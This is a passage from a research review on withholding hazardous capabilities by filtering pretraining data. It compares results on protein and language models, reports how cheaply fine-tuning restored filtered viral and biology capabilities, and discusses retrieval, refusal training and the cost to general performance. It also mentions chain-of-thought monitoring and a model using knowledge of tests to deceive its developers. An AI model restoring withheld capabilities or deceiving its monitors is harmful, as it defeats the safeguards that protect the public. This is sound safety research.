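At 3 billion parameters, the budget allowed only the unfiltered model and models trained with the two broadest filters. Two narrower groups, pathogens on official control lists and influenza A, served as separate test sets.

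They tested the models on three tasks. The first was language modelling, measured as the average loss when the program hides one amino acid at a time. The second was predicting the effects of mutations. If a mutation replaces amino acid a with b at position i, the model's score for it is

s = log p(x_i = b) − log p(x_i = a),

where both probabilities come from the model when position i is hidden. The researchers compared the resulting order of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the third task, a simple classifier used the model's attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch.

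Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and more in larger models. Its effect on mutation prediction was statistically clear only in the two largest models, where the correlation fell by 0.068 and 0.124. Contact prediction precision fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest. Language modelling and mutation prediction on non-viral proteins hardly changed.

The gap widened because training on viral data let the unfiltered models improve more as they grew. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for those with the tier 1 filter. On non-viral mutations, the two groups gained almost equally.

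Filtering harmed some virus families much more than others. Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase in viral loss in the largest model with the tier 1 filter, counting only families with enough test sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. ESM-2 performs poorly on viruses compared with other protein models, so for many viruses there was little capability to withhold or restore. Filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered model handled best.

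### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

To restore the capability, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a capability as recovered at the first checkpoint where a model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives their results for language modelling with the strictest filter. The steps and shares are calculated from the computation they report, and the prices from their assumption that an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34 per cent of its peak speed.

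| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning steps | Share of pretraining tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | 500 or fewer | 0.04% or less | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 1,000–1,500 | 0.08–0.13% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3,500–4,000 | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 3,000–5,000 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

These costs are for the test set on which the model recovered most slowly, made up of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. It recovered sooner on more worrying groups. At 650 million parameters, the model matched the unfiltered one on influenza A and most other human viruses by the first checkpoint, at a cost of about $2 or less. Matching it on pathogens on control lists cost about $4 to $6.

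In the largest model, restoring mutation prediction took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs and cost about $16 to $23, roughly a third of the cost of restoring language modelling. These figures are for average performance over 45 sets of viral measurements, and some individual sets had not fully recovered after 5,000 steps.

The recovery also persisted through further training. When the researchers trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements, its correlation on new viral measurements ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model that had not relearned ended 0.063 lower. The fine-tuning that restored the viral capability slightly reduced ability on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the viral gap it closed.

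The exact figures are less certain than the general result. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained each model once and stopped after 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000. The viral gap was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model might have more to relearn. But they tried only ordinary fine-tuning with one set of settings, and a better attack might need less retraining.

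### The price of the attack on Deep Ignorance

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, a single fine-tuning run that updates every weight, would cost about $50. The original paper reports about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four fine-tuning runs. They assign about 10 chip-hours to this run and price them at $5 per chip-hour.

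A rough calculation supports the estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs.

Finishing this in 10 hours would require about 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed, which is realistic. The original wording could also mean that each run took 17 hours, which would make the price $170.

The $50 cost estimate is sound, but Maiwald and colleagues describe the run as recovering the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues found only a partial recovery. The cost of a full recovery is unknown.

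The cost need not be much higher. At this rate each step costs about half a cent, so an attack ten times as long would cost $500. But more passes through the same papers might bring diminishing returns, and they would not supply facts that the papers leave out.

### Models already in public use

These experiments can precisely define recovery because the researchers also trained an unfiltered model for comparison. People who test a released model often have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

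ESM3-open and Evo 2 are biological models trained without certain viral data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, ESM3-open's developers showed that their filter substantially weakened mutation prediction on viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. The exclusion is therefore at least partly reversible. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the missing capability the fine-tuning had restored.

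OpenAI reports in its documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weight language models it released in 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers who report such filtering do not describe their methods, how much data they removed or what effect it had. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much retraining would restore the withheld capabilities.

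In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

For deciding whether to release a model, this kind of test is more useful than measuring how much retraining restores a capability, because it measures how capable an attacker's model would be. It doesn't show whether filtering helped, since the fine-tuned models might have fallen short of o3 for other reasons. As with any relearning test, the result also depends on the fine-tuning team's skill and data.

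### Whether resistance grows with model size

Researchers also appear to disagree about whether the effects of filtering last longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less relearning as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grows with model size, which they describe as contrary to the earlier result.

Much of the conflict comes from the denominator. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, in proportion to their size, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose the number of relearning tokens grows in proportion to Nᵃ, where N is the number of parameters. The share of pretraining then grows in proportion to

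N^(a−1) if pretraining text grows with N, and Nᵃ if pretraining text is fixed.

For any a between 0 and 1, the share falls with size in the first design and rises in the second, so both teams could be observing the same behaviour.

The protein results fall in this range. As model size grew twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the number of relearning tokens grew between twofold and fivefold, so *a* is between about 0.2 and 0.5. If the text had grown in proportion to model size and the relearning tokens had stayed the same, the share would have fallen. This is only a rough check, because the amount of pretraining also affects how large a gap the filter creates.

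Glarou and Jaggi's results show that a, the exponent relating relearning tokens to model size, also depends on the method. For DETER, the number of relearning tokens rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million as the models grew ninefold, so a is about 0.8. For document filtering, the number fell from 0.13 to 0.10 million, so a is just below zero. Filtered medical models and filtered protein models do differ in a.

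Two opposing effects could explain the difference. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, and larger models did improve faster with each fine-tuning step. But filtering had left them further behind the unfiltered model, and this wider gap outweighed the faster learning. In the medical experiments, the faster learning may have outweighed the gap, perhaps because the PubMed target was so easy to reach.

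Even in the protein models, the evidence that larger models need more tokens to recover is weaker at the top of the size range. Recovering language modelling clearly took more computation at 3 billion parameters than at 650 million, but the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, and the two models' token ranges overlap. Mutation prediction gives clearer support, since recovery took 500 to 1,000 steps in the smaller model and 1,000 to 1,500 in the larger.

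In both studies, relearning takes more computation in larger models. The computation is proportional to N × Nᵃ, so a model ten times as large needs ten times as much even if the token count stays constant. For document filtering in the medical experiments, the token count fell by about a quarter, but the computation still rose about sevenfold.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If a protein model with 300 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens as their largest model, recovery would cost about $4,700 to $7,900, and more if the token count kept rising. That might deter a curious individual, but it would not stop a company, a government or a well-funded group. The missing text would also be no harder to find than it is for a smaller model.

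### Access to data and skill

For hazardous biology in language models, the fine-tuning text probably costs far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting a good dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts, compared with an estimated $50 for the run itself. They base the dataset estimate on the cost of creating WMDP, whose contents are fairly harmless. Dangerous material might be harder to collect, because fewer people have the expertise and they have good reason not to help.

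Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, already labelled by organism, and Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing them because they consider it small. Their estimate of less than $80 is therefore close to the full cost of the attack, whereas the $50 estimate for the language model leaves out the cost of finding and preparing data, which may be the largest expense.

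These results give some support to proposals for restricting access to data on dangerous pathogens. At 650 million parameters, filtering out certain virus families weakened the model on those families but had little effect on the others. A model apparently has to train on a family to become good at it, so keeping the data from attackers could block relearning as well as initial learning. This would work best for unpublished sequences, since people around the world already have copies of the public databases.

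An attacker without viral data can still improve a filtered model's predictions about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model without this training. On a second set of viral measurements, it closed 33 per cent. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead on the first set, so the training probably taught a general skill at predicting mutations and little about viruses. Even so, harmless data made the filtered model more useful in its forget domain, which fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not do for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models.

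The skill required is a further, modest barrier. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people who might misuse a model cannot fine-tune it, but protein models are small enough to be comparatively easy to train and modify. With open weights, only one person needs the skill and the data. Once that person has restored the capability and published the new weights, everyone else can download them without doing any retraining.

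## What a model can do without the withheld knowledge

A model can answer a question about a virus from what it stored in its weights during training or from the text it is processing, such as a document a user pasted into the prompt or a page a search tool returned. Filtering the training data keeps the answer out of the weights, but it does little to the model's ability to read, because a model learns to read from text on every subject.

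### Answering with the text at hand

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions with and without the source text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions from 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP forget set, a collection of papers on hazardous biology. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question and the options, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract.

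The filtered models did well when given the abstract, while models with circuit breaking still did badly. No defence worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

The open-book test is deliberately easy, since the abstract contains the answer and anyone can pick it out. It shows that a filtered model can find a stated fact, but it is weaker evidence that the model could work with an unfamiliar literature. Comparing two laboratory methods or working out why an experiment failed requires background that no single abstract supplies. Questions that depend on several papers would better test how much the missing background matters.

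Small filtered models do poorly when a prompt contains medical terms but not the answer. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models repeated medical terms from the question but almost always misused them. One said red eye was a serious condition and listed red eye among its several causes. Another described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. With token filtering, answers to health questions were three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. These models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably make better use of clues in the question.

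### Search tools and trusted users

Many AI products can search the web, so a user may not have to find the right document themselves. O'Brien and colleagues accept that web search weakens filtering wherever the hazardous information is easy to find, but they argue that the model would then add little, because a person could use the same search tool without it.

They make this point without testing it. It is convincing for questions like those in their open-book test, which a non-expert could answer from the abstract just as easily. It is less convincing when the useful information is spread over dozens of technical papers. An untrained person could find those papers but might not understand them, and a capable model could explain them and adapt them to the person's circumstances. The reply therefore weakens as models get better at using what they read.

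Rathi and Radford see an advantage in filtering even if capable models can learn from a few retrieved examples. A model with no stored knowledge of a subject has to work through the problem in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That gives a monitoring program much more text from which to recognise a dangerous request, and makes the monitor harder to fool with a cleverly worded prompt. But the advantage exists only while a provider runs the model and can read its reasoning, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a monitor.

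A provider can also deliberately use a filtered model's ability to work with information it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the withheld knowledge in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher and a member of the public would then use the same filtered model, and the provider would control access to the database instead of maintaining two sets of weights. The provider could also withdraw a user's access at any time.

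Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the withheld material, without a second pretraining run. Rathi and Radford argue that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Relearning experiments have generally needed little computing power, so most of the difference would have to come from the data, which the developer already has. A retrained model would probably serve specialists better than a database does, because it could draw on the whole subject at once instead of on the few passages that a search returns. With a database, however, no copy of the weights ever contains the knowledge.

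### Inferring facts that no document states

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave hints about it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could piece together such hints during training. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, where "out of context" means that the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt.

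In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a renamed city and a known one. One distance places the renamed city on a circle around the known city. A second leaves two possible points, and a third usually rules one out. To make the task harder, the researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

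When asked which city the name stood for, with no distances in the prompt, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use the identification. When asked to choose a typical food, with alternatives from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57 per cent.

Putting the evidence in the prompt worked much worse than training on it. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it was given up to 200 of the statements and no chance to reason in writing. The open-book test had the opposite result, but there one passage contained the whole answer. Training can combine thousands of weak clues that a model cannot combine when it reads them once.

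In the city experiment, the model had already learned Paris's location, country and food in pretraining, and only had to attach a new name to them. A model trained without virology would have to construct the missing concept itself. Treutlein and colleagues came closer to testing this in a second experiment, where they trained models on pairs of inputs and outputs from arithmetic functions labelled only with random letters. The models could often write out the rule, including unusual ones such as adding 883. They did worse on functions that combined several operations.

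Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, so their judgement may not hold for the far more capable models available now. Later experiments extended the finding to a model's own behaviour. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes report their own tendency to take risks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this result and the city result as examples of the same ability to infer a common pattern from many separate observations.

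All of these experiments used fine-tuning on specially prepared data. Evidence from pretraining is more mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which researchers edited the pretraining text and retrained models. In two of them, deleting or anonymising the mentions of a person or place kept models from learning facts about it. In another, models still recalled some facts even though the two things each fact connects never appeared together in the text. The researchers in that study attributed this to guessing common answers and to transfer from related facts. A model might, for instance, guess a person's birthplace from the language of their name.

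How well a model can infer a fact it has never read probably depends on the kind of fact. One WMDP question asks which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Only an experiment could establish that, and a model that has never read the result has little to infer it from. Another question asks what properties would make a biological agent effective for terrorism, and an intelligent reader could work out much of the answer from general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on questions that didn't show the answer options, which suggests that models with 6.9 billion parameters can infer few facts of either kind, though larger models might manage the second.

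### Skills with no text of their own

Filtering works best when a capability depends on facts in identifiable documents, but some capabilities depend mainly on skills that a model picks up from text about other things. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier targets text containing medical knowledge, while they want to remove text that improves medical ability. The two usually overlap, but a passage can build a skill without mentioning it.

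Grammar is a clear example because researchers can define a construction precisely and find every sentence that contains it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with about 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. One is the rule that speakers use "themselves" rather than "herself" when the subject is a group of adults.

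They ranked the training sentences by influence, an estimate of how much each one contributes to a particular behaviour. The basic formula is

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ,

where f measures how badly the model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, θ stands for its weights, θ₋ᵢ for the weights it would have without sentence i, and N for the number of training sentences. The vectors q and gᵢ are the gradients of f and of the loss on sentence i, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. The score is high when learning to predict sentence i moves the weights in a direction that also improves the model's grammar.

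Of the 60,000 most influential sentences for each phenomenon, at most 34 per cent contained the construction in question, and for 14 of the 15 phenomena the share was under 19 per cent. Dai and colleagues then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences without the construction and trained the models again. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. For the five phenomena with enough examples to compare, removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction.

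A filter that searched for the construction would have kept all of those indirect sentences. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was fairly specific to one skill. This gives some support to Rathi and Radford's suggestion that developers could filter text by its measured influence instead of its subject. But removing the sentences weakened the models' grammar without eliminating it, and the largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had never learned well.

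Influence scores also need checking. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without particular constructions and facts, and found that the highest-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the target. They also cite an earlier experiment with invented words, in which models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones. The importance of indirect evidence may therefore vary with the skill and the test. None of this work concerns hazardous abilities.

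The skills used in cyber attacks are probably harder to withhold than grammar, because a programmer looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit. Deleting malicious code and descriptions of known attacks from the training data would deprive a model of specific facts, but the model would still learn from ordinary software to read code, follow data through a program and test for errors. Removing ordinary software as well would leave the model unable to assist with programming.

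Roland and colleagues treated cybersecurity as a separate subject in their experiment with removable modules, and deleting the cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting texts on the subject. This test measures familiarity with the literature, so it doesn't show whether a model that programs well could still find an unknown flaw.

Hazardous biology also takes skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that their benchmark tests factual knowledge, while real misuse may require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. But if a task needs both skill and specialised facts, withholding the facts may be enough to prevent it. If the missing facts can be worked out with general skill, as when a program is available to inspect, withholding them only delays the attacker.

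### Refusing requests in a missing subject

A model that lacks medical knowledge may still try to answer medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against dispositions, such as the tendency to try, than against facts. Developers may want a filtered model to refuse, because its guesses could mislead people and a user could supply the missing text. This raises the question of whether a model can learn to refuse requests about a subject it has never studied.

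Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally. They then tried new examples of both kinds, using Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals, and repeated the training three times. The results depended on the filter:

| Filter used in pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
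|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

Token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, made refusal training more effective. Loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens visible, made little difference. The document-filtered model had trouble telling which requests to refuse, although it did somewhat better when it was trained to refuse with a special token instead of a sentence.

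Research on toxic language had suggested that removing unwanted text makes a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on less toxic text produced less of it but were worse at recognising it. These models were also harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. As the share of toxic text in pretraining rose, models became better at classifying toxicity and represented it more distinctly in their activations. They produced more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity after training worked better on them. Too much toxic text seemed to reverse part of this benefit.

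The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the models have to recognise different things. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medicine can separate health questions from other requests by noticing unfamiliar tokens. A toxic sentence usually consists of ordinary words, so a model needs examples to learn to judge how the writer uses them.

The comparison of filters fits this explanation. A model trained with token removal almost never sees medical terms, so they stand out when they appear in a request. A model trained with loss masking reads medical terms throughout training, and one trained with document filtering sees them in the documents the filter keeps. Both did worse than the model trained with token removal.

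Simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activations could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model, and the small difference shrank as the models grew. Small token-filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease than unfiltered or document-filtered models. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to train it to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering those about neurology.

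If the model refuses requests because they contain unfamiliar tokens, it might also refuse harmless requests about other subjects rare in its training data, and it might answer hazardous requests phrased in everyday words. The ordinary requests in the experiment were about familiar subjects, so they would not have revealed the first problem.

Part of the disagreement could also come from whether researchers filter out whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford's document filter made refusals harder to teach, much as in the toxicity studies, and only token removal brought a clear improvement. Applying token removal to toxic text would help show whether the subject or the filtering method matters more.

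Rathi and Radford are more optimistic than O'Brien and colleagues about using filters to shape dispositions. They suggest removing stories about misaligned AI, which might encourage a model to behave like the characters, and information about how developers test and monitor models, which a model could use to deceive the developers. They expect their results to extend to both kinds of text but have tested neither. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about the difference between facts and tendencies, removing information about testing and monitoring is more likely to work, because a model needs specific documents to learn how a particular test works.

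## What narrowing costs in general performance

Narrowing a model can reduce its general ability and its knowledge of the retained domain closest to what was removed, and it can require extra computation. These effects don't rise and fall together. For example, when Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from a pretraining corpus, their largest model became slightly better at predicting ordinary web text but clearly worse at answering biology questions.

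The table shows how much ability models lost under each method, in the units each study used. General loss is the average loss on web documents that the medical filter keeps, and biology task loss is the loss on the correct answers to biology exam questions. A positive change in either means damage. The core compute ratio is the compute ratio on ordinary text, where 1 means no damage.

| Study and model | Method | Retain domain as a whole | Closest retain domain |
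|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Strict document filter | Four-benchmark average 0.5 points lower | Plotted without figures |
| | Weak document filter | Four-benchmark average 1.8 points higher | Plotted without figures |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | Document filter | General loss −0.02 | Biology task loss +0.44 |
| | Token filter | General loss +0.06 | Biology task loss +1.01 |
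| | Document filter and RMU | General loss +0.06 | Biology task loss +1.13 |
| | DETER | General loss +0.01 | Biology task loss +0.59 |
| Lee and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | UNDO | MMLU score 4.88% lower | – |
| Roland and colleagues, 26 million | Filtering | Core compute ratio 0.96 | – |
| | GRAM | Core compute ratio 0.94 | – |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 8 million to 3 billion | Viral protein filter | Loss on non-viral proteins within 0.008 of unfiltered | – |

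### Ability in unrelated subjects

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on four public benchmarks. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and PIQA covers everyday physical situations. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the continuation of an everyday scene that makes sense. The table gives accuracy for every combination of filters the team tried. "Strict" means the blocklist alone, and "weak" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

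| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strict | Strict | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Strict | Weak | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak | Weak | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| Weak | Strict | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

Averaged over the four tests, three of the four filtered models beat the unfiltered one. Most of that gain comes from LAMBADA, which is an unstable measure here. O'Brien and colleagues report a LAMBADA score of 47.1 per cent for the unfiltered model in this comparison but 51.9 per cent in another, and brief training on multiple-choice questions raised its score by almost ten points. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models' averages range from 0.8 points below the unfiltered model's to 0.2 points above.

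The only consistent sign of a loss in general performance is on MMLU, where every filter lowered the score, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Some of this drop may be intended, because MMLU's subjects include virology. The two models with the strict filter in the annealing phase scored lowest, which suggests the drop comes mainly from discarding scientific papers late in training. But the team trained only one model for each combination, and the multiple-choice practice lowered the unfiltered model's MMLU score by 2.1 points, so differences this small may be due to chance. They are also much smaller than the losses from Tamirisa and colleagues' tamper-resistant training.

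The team also tested high-school and college biology, the nearest harmless subjects, but the paper shows those scores only in a plot. Its claim of no apparent damage is about abilities outside biology.

Filtering can even improve a model's performance on the text it keeps. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus but kept the number of training steps the same, so the filtered model trained on 1.25 times as much of the remaining text. This probably explains why its general loss fell by 0.02. The measure also favours the filter, because the same classifier chose which documents to remove and which to test on. If it misclassifies nutrition articles as medicine, they are missing from both the training data and the test.

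Token filtering and RMU each raised general loss by 0.06 in the largest models, so those models gave the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability on average. DETER raised it by only 0.01, partly because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression at that size. In smaller models, they found that increasing the suppression strength up to a certain point made relearning much slower and raised general loss only slightly. Beyond that point, general loss kept rising while resistance to relearning hardly improved.

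Too little distillation may explain the 4.88 per cent drop in Gemma's MMLU score, but UNDO is also designed to allow some loss. The student only has to reach 95 per cent of the performance of a teacher that unlearning has already weakened. In arithmetic, training could therefore stop when the student reaches 76 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with about 88 per cent for the original model.

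Removable modules also reduce the model's general performance. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with children's stories, GRAM had a core ratio of 0.94, meaning that it lost the equivalent of 6 per cent of the unfiltered model's training on ordinary stories. When the researchers reserved a fifth of the text for restricted topics and divided it among 4 to 20 modules, the core ratio stayed at about 0.88, so the number of modules made little difference.

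The share of text reserved for the modules may matter more. The first experiment restricted only 4 of 48 story topics. For the 800-million-parameter models, the restricted text was only 1 per cent as large as the ordinary text. At this size, GRAM performed nearly as well on ordinary text as the unfiltered model, and filtering had a core ratio of 0.99. These experiments also differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

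The protein models provide the strongest evidence that filtering can leave the retain domain unharmed. Maiwald and colleagues tested 3,000 non-viral sequences and could rule out a change in loss of more than 0.02 in either direction. This is more informative than failing to find a difference, which can also happen when a test is too small. In the two largest sizes, the filtered models were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better than unfiltered ones at predicting which parts of non-viral proteins touch. Reversing the filter did more harm than applying it, as fine-tuning 650-million-parameter models until their viral ability returned raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026.

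### Why biology suffers when medicine goes

All four methods Glarou and Jaggi tested made their models worse at biology. One reason is that filtering removes biology text by mistake. More than half of the text their document filter removed was not medical, and biology is the subject a classifier is most likely to confuse with medicine.

Even a perfect filter for medical text would do some damage to a model's knowledge of biology, because medical writing also covers biology. For example, removing an article about diabetes may also remove an explanation of how cells respond to insulin, a standard topic in biology courses. Training a model against medical text can do further damage, because it may alter internal features that the model uses for both subjects.

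Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on the correct answers to both medical and biology questions. Dividing the increase in biology loss by the increase in medical loss gives a rough measure of how much damage spills over:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Token filter | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
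| Document filter and RMU | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DETER | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With either kind of filtering, biology loss rose roughly a quarter to a third as much as medical loss, and larger models were no better than small ones at sparing biology. DETER became more selective as model size increased. It includes the document filter, so subtracting the filter's effect shows what suppression adds. In the smallest model, suppression added 2.55 to medical loss and 0.52 to biology loss. In the largest, it added 2.82 and 0.15, respectively.

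DETER's ratio is low partly because it makes a model's medical predictions much worse than plain ignorance would, which increases the figure that the biology loss is divided by. The biology loss itself is a more useful measure for a developer who cares mainly about biology, and it was smallest with the document filter at every size.

The token filter's results are surprising because Rathi and Radford found that token filtering harms biology less than document filtering for the same rise in medical loss. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the token filter removed more medical knowledge, but the damage to biology grew almost exactly in proportion. The two results may be compatible because Rathi and Radford compared the filters at many strengths and measured loss on articles, while this comparison by Glarou and Jaggi used only one or two strengths and scored exam answers.

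The choice of test can change the conclusion. In the 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised loss 1.29 times as much on biology preprints as on PubMed articles, so by this measure it harmed biology more than medicine. On exam answers, it harmed biology only about a third as much as medicine. The rise in PubMed loss may be small because much of the wording of a medical article is predictable without medical knowledge.

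A test of general ability can miss severe damage to the closest retain domain. In the extreme case, Glarou and Jaggi trained a 113-million-parameter model with pretraining and suppression sharing the optimiser's running averages. Compared with an unfiltered model, its loss was 0.01 lower on general web text but 25.6 higher on biology preprints, which made it useless in biology. With separate averages, the loss on biology preprints was 0.57 higher.

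More precise suppression reduces the spillover but is less durable. In another experiment on the smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi suppressed only the tokens that a classifier had labelled medical, instead of whole documents. In one version, biology loss rose 1.04 times as much as medical loss, compared with 1.11 times for whole documents. However, the model withstood only 2.4 times as much relearning as a filtered model, compared with 3.1 times for whole documents. They suspect that errors in the token labels account for part of the difference.

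Starting suppression early also limits the spillover. In the 521-million-parameter models, biology task loss rose by 0.70 when suppression began at the start of training and by 1.02 when it began 60 per cent of the way through.

Removing viral proteins from a protein model's training data caused no comparable damage, even though viral and non-viral proteins consist of the same amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that training on viral proteins does little to improve a model's predictions about other proteins. The broadest filter removed less than 5 per cent of the collection, including almost two million non-viral proteins removed because they resembled viral ones. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20 per cent of their corpus, so the amount of deleted data may also explain part of the contrast.

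Knowledge from other organisms did transfer to viral proteins. Filtering harmed predictions about the fitness of mutated viral proteins more than predictions about their stability. Stability depends largely on how proteins hold their shape, which a model can learn from any organism, while fitness depends more on what the protein does for the virus. Transfer between two subjects therefore need not be equal in both directions, and a developer can remove a subject with little loss of general performance if other subjects contribute to it but don't depend on it.

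Roland and colleagues offer some evidence for why certain subjects separate cleanly. When they deleted a module, the increase in loss on its subject was concentrated in a few specialised tokens. The model still predicted most of the surrounding language well because it had learned that language from other text. When they gradually switched a module on, the capability returned to its full level without changing performance on ordinary text. They warn that their method may not cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily, and that perhaps no method can.

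### The cost of computation

Filtering adds little computation if the developer was going to train a new model anyway. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most expensive filter, with the classifier in both phases, added 0.83 per cent to the arithmetic operations in a training run. Using the classifier only in annealing reduced this to 0.61 per cent. The larger figure breaks down as follows:

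| Step | Share of the operations in one training run |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic documents to train the classifier | 0.42% |
| Labelling documents with a large language model | 0.14% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on the pretraining data | 0.22% |
| Running the classifier on the annealing data | 0.02% |

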